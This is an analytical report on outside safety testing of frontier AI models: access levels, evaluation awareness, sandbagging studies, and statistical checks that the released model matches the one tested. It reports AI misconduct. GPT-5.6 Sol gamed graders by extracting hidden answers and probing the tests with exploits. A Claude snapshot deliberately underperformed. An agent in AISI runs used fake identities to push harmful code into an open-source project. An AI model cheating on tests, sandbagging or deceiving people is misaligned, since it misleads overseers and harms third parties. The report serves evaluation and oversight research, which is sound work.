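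AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 are a reason not to rely on what a model writes about its own situation. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the older model. Apollo used different tasks and saw Opus 4.6 mention evaluation often, so even the rate of such mentions depends heavily on who runs the tests and how.

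### Fine-tuning and access to the model's internals

Most outside testing is black-box, meaning the tester sends text to the model and reads what comes back. Deeper access may include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses. It may also include activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and gradients, which show how small changes to the weights would change the output.

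A tester with only black-box access can't say with much confidence that a model has no hidden abilities. The model may have learned to refuse a dangerous task without forgetting how to do it, and some fine-tuning might bring the ability back. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger), because the tester would have to find the trigger by chance among an enormous number of possible inputs.

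Anthropic used internal access to study the problem that had stopped Apollo. Its researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated and reran tests. They concluded that awareness of testing might modestly reduce the model's concerning behaviour, and that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would have behaved only slightly worse than the one they observed. This is more direct evidence than anyone could get by reading the model's replies, but a tester with black-box access can't repeat the experiment and has to rely on Anthropic's report.

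Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full internal access on a closed model. The evidence that such access uncovers more problems comes from models whose weights are public.

Developers have serious security reasons to restrict access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and activations and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A fine-tuning recipe that removes a model's refusals would be valuable to criminals if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by letting testers run the deeper methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

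### Background information

A tester who doesn't know that a system prompt forbids a topic may conclude that the model lacks knowledge of the topic when it is actually following instructions. Without background information, testers can report what a model did, but they often can't explain it or tell whether the model would do it again in normal use.

For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about what might make the results misleading. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in both the measured abilities and the review of the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. A company can make this kind of disclosure easily, because it need not hand over the results themselves.

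METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public evidence. Anthropic answered over two dozen questions about its February 2026 risk report and shared a draft of an internal review of the report. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers can see where they are relying on material that they, and possibly METR, can't check.

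### Grading access

Every company and tester describes access differently, which makes it hard to discuss proposals for "appropriate" access, the term used in the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues sorted the options into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Queries to the model, training checkpoints and safeguards-removed variants; chain of thought; filters that the tester can switch on and off | System prompt, outline of training topics, design and performance of safeguards, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
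| **AL2** | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| **AL3** | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct testing of the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

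They believe the levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's developers. They admit that the Code is open to interpretation, and they could judge current practice only from public documents.

AISI's sabotage test of Opus 4.6 falls below AL1 because of time alone. AISI's published account describes conversations with an early snapshot, which is black-box access. The grade for information is less clear. Anthropic promised AISI a minimally redacted copy of its internal capabilities report, which is close to something Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. But in the card, published at launch, Anthropic wrote that AISI "will" receive this report, so it may have arrived too late to help plan the tests.

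For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied updated answers to METR's questionnaire and a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent. METR learned of internal benchmark scores and of incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. In some respects, this is more information than AL1 requires. METR doesn't list fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations, so its access to the model fits AL1. Without dates, nobody can grade how much time it had. METR called this evaluation "an excellent step forward", which suggests how limited outside access usually is.

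### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of good access

METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates this from the model's success rate on software tasks of many lengths.

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it.

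The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

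METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

The estimate was unstable because of the model's behaviour and flaws in the tasks, and more days or deeper access might not have fixed that. An unstable estimate is therefore poor evidence that a developer obstructed the test. Worse access could even have made the estimate look more stable, because a tester who doesn't notice cheating counts those attempts as successes and ends up confident in an overestimate.

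METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught so much open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR noted that no test of a finished model can distinguish real improvement from concealment. That requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a tester with only an account on the model doesn't have.

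### Reluctance or ordinary causes

Access that shrinks as models become more capable suggests reluctance. AISI's access to Anthropic's models does not clearly fit this pattern. AISI had eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for the stronger Opus 4.6, but the three days cover only the sabotage test. AISI and CAISI also assessed Opus 4.6's cyber abilities, its safeguards and its potential to help with weapons. CAISI had one week for each model. By June, AISI had enough access to Mythos 5 to fill four sections of the system card.

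METR's access to OpenAI's models grew while the models improved, from seven days with GPT-4.5 to three weeks with GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited the wider access and better methods for a more meaningful evaluation than before. The period then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a smaller release. Comparing only the number of days can easily lead someone to mistake a drop like this for reduced cooperation. The comparison is fairer when the same tester runs the same kind of test on releases of similar importance, and a drop under those conditions would deserve an explanation.

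A developer also raises suspicion by giving one tester a tool and refusing it to another, though differences in the testers' security may explain this. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. A small private evaluator may be unable to protect such material as well as a government institute can. A refusal is harder to justify if both testers have similar protections and are doing similar work.

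A developer's past practice also helps in judging its reasons for restricting access. Charnock and colleagues found that OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities for earlier models, so a claim that providing them is technically impossible would be weak. A claim that they have become too dangerous is more plausible, because a leak involving a 2026 model could do more damage than one involving an earlier model.

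A 2026 security incident shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. In AISI's tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in all but two of them. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment.

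This would look like a company cutting off testers after an embarrassing result to an outsider who knew only the dates, but it would also be a sensible response to an agent attacking a third party's software. The security explanation would be much stronger if Anthropic applied the pause to every tester doing similar work and lifted it once the containment was ready. Singling out AISI, or keeping the pause in place after the repairs, would weaken that explanation.

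Release deadlines probably explain why many tests are short. Anthropic's staff left out 3 of the 40 tasks in a public cyber benchmark for Opus 4.6, citing infrastructure and time, and their system card includes a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure. A company that also cuts its internal tests is less likely to be targeting outside testers. This is only a partial defence, since the company chooses the launch date.

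Staff time is also a real constraint, because employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate with testers and using standard terms, so that each test doesn't begin with a new negotiation. A developer's claim that it lacks staff becomes less believable as it gains experience with outside tests.

It also helps to see what a developer offers instead, because a developer with a genuine constraint on one kind of access has little reason to refuse all the others. A company that can only allow a week of testing could provide log-probabilities to reduce the number of queries testers need, or fuller information so they waste less time. One that wants to protect its training methods could allow deeper use of the model through a secure interface. These substitutes are imperfect, and none would make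 a backdoor easy to find in black-box testing.

Outsiders rarely have the information to make this judgement. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided, but not what METR requested and didn't get. If testers published both lists, with the developer's reason for each refusal, readers could compare the reasons across models.

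## When testers receive a different version from the one released

Even a tester with plenty of time and deep access can end up testing the wrong model. The tested and released versions can differ in several ways, and each calls for a different check. The tester may get a checkpoint that the developer saved before training ended. It may get a version tuned to do well on the test, for instance one trained to refuse the requests that testers usually make. It may get a version that shows less ability than the release, either because the model is weaker or because training has suppressed something it can still do. The developer may also serve testers' accounts differently from everyone else's, which is easy if it knows which accounts are theirs.

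Developers also make most of these changes between the tested and released versions openly and for good reasons, so it helps to check how precisely they describe the difference and whether anyone else can measure it.

### Checkpoints that developers declared

OpenAI (2025) disclosed in its February system card for GPT-4.5 that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". In describing METR's work, OpenAI didn't say how old the checkpoint was or what had changed since. It gave only a general caution that figures for the production model "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. In quick experiments, METR found that the checkpoint performed between GPT-4o and o1, which fitted the benchmark figures OpenAI had shared. That is somewhat reassuring, but the gap between those two models was wide. OpenAI also ran a final automated round of its own dangerous-capability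 tests on the launched model, so it had a direct comparison that METR lacked.

AISI received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch, and Apollo received one too. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, both testers call theirs an early snapshot, while Anthropic calls them "late pre-deployment snapshots". Both descriptions can be true, since a snapshot from the last weeks of training is late in the process but earlier than the release. A reader can't tell from either description how much training remained.

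Anthropic went further than OpenAI. It compared the snapshots with the final model, reported no significant differences on the dimensions that it or the testers had studied, and said it expected the outside findings to be reasonably representative. It gave no figures with this statement, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference would have counted as significant. AISI had found that 16.6% of the snapshot's outputs mentioned being evaluated, compared with 3.5% for the older Sonnet 4. If the last stretch of training had changed that rate, AISI couldn't have found out until the launch.

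In April 2026, OpenAI gave testers different versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio received two pre-release checkpoints with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that these "differ slightly from the deployed model" and says SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the deployed one. CAISI and AISI received what OpenAI calls a representative launch checkpoint and another that refused fewer requests. Any difference between SecureBio's biology results and CAISI's could therefore come from the testing methods, the model versions, or both.

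SecureBio's figures give a rough idea of what "slightly" might mean. SecureBio (2026) measured 53.2% for the later checkpoint on World Class Bio, a test of 96 questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the newer model scores 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The gap of about six points is much larger than the 0.6-point margin SecureBio gave for the April score, and SecureBio doesn't explain the difference.

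Refusals could explain part of the gap, since the April checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio counted those as wrong answers, leaving them out would raise the score to 53.2 ÷ 0.951, or about 55.9%, and the remaining gap would be three points. Further training or a change in settings or grading might account for the rest. The software that ran the model is a less likely cause, because SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's Codex, but Sol also scored 68% without it. A tester who found a gap of this size after an undeclared switch would have to consider the same ordinary explanations.

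OpenAI attributes AISI's failure to verify GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards to "a configuration issue in the version provided". The issue could have been accidental or deliberate. OpenAI disclosed it in its own system card, which counts slightly in its favour. The disclosure would count for more if OpenAI had then promptly sent AISI a corrected version.

### When the weights are final and the setup is not

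Some testers were getting finished models by late 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular all tested the "locked checkpoint", presumably the weights that OpenAI had fixed for release. The remaining difference was in how they ran the model. Its main new feature was compaction, which lets it continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows in its own cyber tests. Irregular had the software needed for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it much.

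OpenAI described the model as the most capable at cyber tasks it had yet deployed, and credited compaction with much of the gain. Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges to GPT-5's 11, and none of the 6 hard ones to GPT-5's one. The declared difference in setup explains this disagreement better than the possibility that Irregular received a weaker model, which an outsider might suspect from the conclusions alone. It is probably not a complete explanation, because METR tried compaction and saw no significant gain, Apollo saw a small and uneven one, and Irregular's challenges weren't the same as OpenAI's.

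For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, METR (2026) lists "the final checkpoint" among the things OpenAI provided. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints and reports results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". As SecureBio's phrasing suggests, a tester normally has only the developer's word for which version it holds.

Both also received a "railfree" version. SecureBio explains that such a version has the system's filters switched off and lacks the refusals a model learns in training. On one task, which measured whether a model could get around DNA order screening, the launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score.

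SecureBio waited until after the limited release to test the safeguards, and tested them on the model users were getting. That model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Testing in this order seems sensible, and SecureBio states which version each result belongs to.

### Llama 4 Maverick and o3

The best-known case of a version tuned for the test involves LMArena, a site where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. When Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, second overall behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download was different.

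LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one, optimised for chat, happened to do well on LMArena. It also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, by then Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results "a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

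Meta had disclosed the experimental version in its announcement, but most readers missed it. LMArena could also establish within days whether the versions differed, because it could run the released model itself.

The early version of OpenAI's o3 did better than the release, which is the opposite of the problem with an unfinished checkpoint. OpenAI previewed this reasoning model in December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. It released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, reported that the released model scored about 10%.

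Epoch offered several ordinary explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and the problem sets differed, with 180 problems in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's. An OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, said that the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

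OpenAI had run the December FrontierMath test itself, so the mismatch was between what it advertised and what it released. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a benchmark of visual puzzles, was in a position closer to a safety tester's because it tested both versions. The preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit, and the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. The foundation reported that OpenAI had confirmed the two were different models.

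Someone who used the preview to judge how dangerous o3 was would have overestimated the danger, and a customer who used it to decide whether to pay for o3 would also have been misled. The direction of a difference therefore matters as much as its size, and which direction is worrying depends on the property being tested. A test of dangerous abilities can give false reassurance if the tested model is weaker than the released one, and a test of refusals can do so if the tested model is more cautious.

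### Scores that disagree with the developer's own

The simplest check is to compare the tester's scores with the developer's. If the tester's scores are much lower on similar tasks, the tester may have received a weaker version. It may also have received the right version but run it with fewer tokens or poorer software, as seems to have happened to some extent with Irregular. Asking the developer for its settings and rerunning a few tasks with them should show which explanation is right.

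When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it checked for signs that it was underestimating the model. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and fell between the predictions of two trends METR had fitted to earlier models. OpenAI's benchmark scores also suggested that METR was not underestimating the model, and METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and METR assumed this was true without verifying it. METR thought it unlikely that the model had misled it, but called its evidence weak.

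These comparisons are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so half the estimated time horizon would still have fallen inside it. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than the intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike.

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show how easily a weaker version could go unnoticed. On expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time (±15.9 points), while the previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time (±19.2 points). These ranges overlap so much that AISI could hardly have used the totals to tell which model it had. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. But a model that succeeds a tenth of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten attempts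 in a row, so ten failures would not have shown that AISI had the older model.

Matching scores from the developer and the tester prove little if both tested the same weak checkpoint. A developer that wanted to hide an ability from the tester could measure its own scores on the version it handed over. This would be harder to keep up after launch, when the developer wants customers to know how good the model is. If it then advertises coding scores well above what the tester measured, the tester can ask why the scores differ.

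To detect a version that the developer has tuned to pass, testers need to compare its results on questions the developer could have anticipated with its results on questions the developer has never seen. Much better results on the familiar questions suggest that someone trained the model for them. Testers therefore need to write some of their own questions and keep them private. When AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI reported the result on malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. AISI's technique worked on all of them, so the result gave no false reassurance. If the model had refused them all, readers would have wanted to know how it did on other queries.

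### Looking for abilities that a model conceals

Sandbagging is when a model performs worse on a test than it could. A developer could train a model to do this, but it can also happen without any intention to deceive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or might train a model to stop refusing and end up with one that gives poor answers instead of refusing openly. The second problem could affect safeguards-removed variants, since developers make them by reducing refusals. A variant that an honest developer supplied to show a model's full ability could therefore understate it.

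The model may also underperform on purpose without the developer's direction. Apollo found that the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did this when clues in its instructions suggested that a high score would lead the developer to remove its knowledge. A tester who discovers a hidden ability therefore still doesn't know whether the developer or the model hid it.

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied how well testers can detect sandbagging. They set up a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models. Two of them did badly on some tasks unless the prompt contained a kind of password. To prove that these two had the ability, the team had to show that the password raised the score by at least ten points on one or more tasks. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd behaviors that might arouse suspicion.

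The second team received the models and their scores on tasks in coding, science, reasoning, hacking and tic-tac-toe, but did not know which models were sandbagging. For comparison, it also had a small model that it knew to be honest. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In a later phase, it could also train each model on up to sixteen correct answers from a stronger one. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

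| | Without training the models | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. In the first phase, the team was more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and it recommended one of the actual sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. Measurements of internal activity had flagged that sandbagger, but they had also flagged harmless quirks, and the team didn't trust them enough to use them. Training then exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team became less suspicious of the one it had caught, so it still caught only one.

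The most useful result was that light fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance on it. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where the second sandbagger was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think fine-tuning would probably have caught that model. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score after one example can mean either that the model was holding back or that it hadn't understood what the task required.

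Taylor and colleagues warn against generalizing the detection rates from these results. The study had only ten models, including those from an earlier practice round, and one team of detectives. Both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same base model, and underperformance that depends on a password may be easier to undo than other kinds.

The team had the models' weights, so it could use fine-tuning, the best method in the study. Outside testers can rarely fine-tune closed models. But they can compare a new model with its predecessors, and eventually with the released version. The study's rules prevented the team from comparing the five models with one another or working out which public models they came from.

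If fine-tuning a model on one or two demonstrations raises its performance, a tester can report the higher score as its estimate of what the model can do, without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Accusing the developer of concealing the ability would require much more evidence.

Fine-tuning also can't reveal a capability the model doesn't have. If the developer provides a checkpoint saved before the model learned to write exploits, fine-tuning it on one demonstration is unlikely to teach it the skill. The tester would have to wait for the release and repeat the test.

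### Running the same tasks after release

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from cues such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. American regulators accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen admitted what it had done and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

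None of the AI cases described above shows a developer doing anything like this. But it would be technically simpler for an AI developer than it was for Volkswagen, because the tester logs in under an account that the developer set up. A tester that uses only this account cannot see whether other users get a different version, just as a regulator that tests a car only in the laboratory cannot see how it performs on the road.

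Testers can check whether they were given the released version by repeating their tasks after launch on two accounts at the same time: the one the developer provided and an ordinary one bought with no visible link to the tester. If the two accounts give matching results that differ from those before launch, the developer has probably changed the model or its setup since then, or the tester had an earlier checkpoint. If the official account still gives the old results while the ordinary one doesn't, the developer is serving testers differently. That difference could be left over from the test, such as a filter that nobody switched back on, so the next step is to ask the developer. Testers could ask developers to agree in advance to such account purchases, without being told when they will happen or who will make them.

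The comparison is valid only if the tester keeps everything else the same. AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so a rerun with fewer tokens would produce a lower score from an identical model. METR believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which can shift its time horizon.

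Filters also make testers depend on the developer to repeat tests on dangerous subjects, because only the developer can switch the filters off again. A developer that had supplied a weaker version before launch could supply it again for the rerun.

Testers can include harmless tasks in the original test that the ordinary product will also attempt, such as general programming or difficult but innocuous biology. These tasks reveal little about danger, but a tester can repeat them on any account, and a clear change in the results suggests that the tester was given a different model from the one released. The developer will have seen the original questions by then and could have trained on them, so it helps if the tester holds back a comparable set for the rerun. With enough saved answers, a tester can also use statistical methods to detect differences in the text that are too slight to alter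 a score.

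## Comparing the tested and released models through their outputs

Suppose a tester kept the tested model's 250 answers to 25 prompts. After the launch, the tester sends the same prompts to the released model and collects another 250 answers. Language model outputs are partly random, so the two sets will differ even if the model hasn't changed. The tester needs to know whether they differ more than two sets from a single model would, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

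The test assumes that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution (the null hypothesis). It can go wrong by flagging an honest developer (a false alarm) or by missing a real difference. The tester fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 1%, and looks for a method with as much power as possible, where power is the probability of flagging a model that does differ.

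Comparing only the models' scores discards most of the evidence in their outputs. Two models can each fail 40% of a set of coding problems while writing completely different wrong answers, and comparing the full text of those answers can reveal the difference. Full-text comparison also works on prompts that have no right answer.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two sets using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It depends on a kernel *k*, a function that scores how alike two answers to the same prompt are. Let *P* be the tested model's distribution and *Q* the released model's. If *p* and *p*′ are independent answers from *P*, and *q* and *q*′ are independent answers from *Q*, then

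MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

where E stands for the average. The formula adds up the average similarity within each model's answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models. If the models are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat down" match at three positions out of four. Suppose two answers from the same model agree at 10 positions on average, but an answer from the tested model and one from the released model agree at only 8. The MMD is then 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. Whether 4 is large depends on how much the value varies by chance, which a permutation test can measure:

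1. Calculate the MMD between the 250 stored answers and the 250 new ones.
2. Mix all 500 answers together, ignoring which model wrote each one.
3. Split the mixture at random into two groups of 250 and calculate the MMD between them.
4. Do this for 999 random splits.
5. Count the splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. Add one and divide by 1,000 to get the *p*-value.
6. Flag the released model if the *p*-value is no higher than the chosen false-alarm rate.

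If a single model wrote all 500 answers, the original grouping is equivalent to a random split, so its MMD is unlikely to be unusually large. If only 12 of the 999 random splits have an MMD at least as large as the original grouping's, the *p*-value is 1.3%, and a tester using a 5% threshold would flag the model.

Permutation needs only the stored answers, so it suits a tester whose access has ended. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead sampled the reference model repeatedly to estimate how the MMD varies. They found the same trends with permutation, though it can somewhat reduce the test's power.

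Their kernel compares answers position by position, so it can't distinguish two models that use the same words equally often at each position but combine them differently. Other kernels can in principle detect any difference, but they may need far more data. The simplest one checks for exact duplicates, and a few hundred long answers may not contain any.

### From simulations to commercial services

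Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. Each model continued each of 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles about 10 times. They then altered the models in ways that a company might. They quantized some, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing costs. They watermarked others, which biases the choice of words so that the company can later recognise its own text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%.

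The results behind that median vary widely between models. The test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time, but detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an unchanged model. A clean result therefore means little unless the tester knows how well the test works on that kind of model and change.

The test also flagged models after small amounts of extra training. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, the test flagged the new version more than half the time after only 42 updates to the weights. This happened even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If a developer trained a model for three more weeks after handing it over, the test would probably flag it, whatever the training was for, and even a trivial correction could produce a flag. Because the test checks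 whether two models are identical, a flag doesn't show whether they differ in a way that affects the tester's findings, which is mostly what the tester wants to know.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) that nine companies used to sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate genuine answers themselves. They ran each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half the runs flagged it. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper discloses.

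All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, since its answers also seemed less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could explain. A large MMD also doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in ability. Across the services, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their coding scores differed.

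*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports the same test on three shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of well-known models. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on both competition mathematics and science questions, and a separate identification method also found deviations. The paper cautions that a pass does not prove that a reseller serves the right model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A test with too few answers will also pass almost any model.

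### Honest changes and authorised configurations

Many routine changes alter a model's answers without changing the model. Different chips and serving software can round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word early in an answer and, as a result, much of what follows. A company may also lower the weights' precision, edit the system prompt or change how long the model reasons before it answers.

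Ristea and Mavroudis measured how often the configuration OpenAI uses to serve its models appears to change. OpenAI's older interface returns a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that it says identifies the configuration behind the reply. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt each time from a single account, with a fixed seed and the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) at zero, so that only the time varied on their side.

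| Model name requested | Share of replies with the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, no date | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, no date | 7.2% | 223 |

These figures show that the fingerprint isn't a stable label for a tested configuration, even when the model name includes a date, so a tester would learn very little from seeing a new fingerprint after launch. But the figures don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and many of the fingerprints may only reflect different machines or software.

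Ristea and Mavroudis also conclude that this much variation would defeat methods that treat a model's outputs as a direct stand-in for its identity. Counting codes can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the answers differ between codes.

The fingerprint does carry some information. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 version, which it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, while the May and November versions shared none with any other name. But a dishonest developer could return any code, and OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

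*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often honest changes cause false alarms by running the open model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. Gao and colleagues' test flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services only with the default configuration, their own measurements also produced false alarms, 68.6% of the time.

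When the researchers quadrupled the number of coding tasks, the average false-alarm rate across six settings with open-weight models rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. The answers do differ between configurations, so a larger sample makes the difference easier to detect. A tester who responds to a doubtful flag by running more queries could become more confident in a false accusation.

A test that ignores small differences can miss dishonest changes, because honest changes can be larger. Lu and colleagues tested three altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B, including the official release compressed to 4 bits and a version with its refusals removed. On a standardised scale, these lay 1.7 to 3.1 units from the default, while three of the honest configurations lay 4.6 to 13.5 units away. With a tolerance wide enough to clear the honest services, the test detected none of the altered versions. This is a problem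 for safety testers because a model that has lost its refusals can behave more like the original on coding tasks than the original does with a different reasoning setting.

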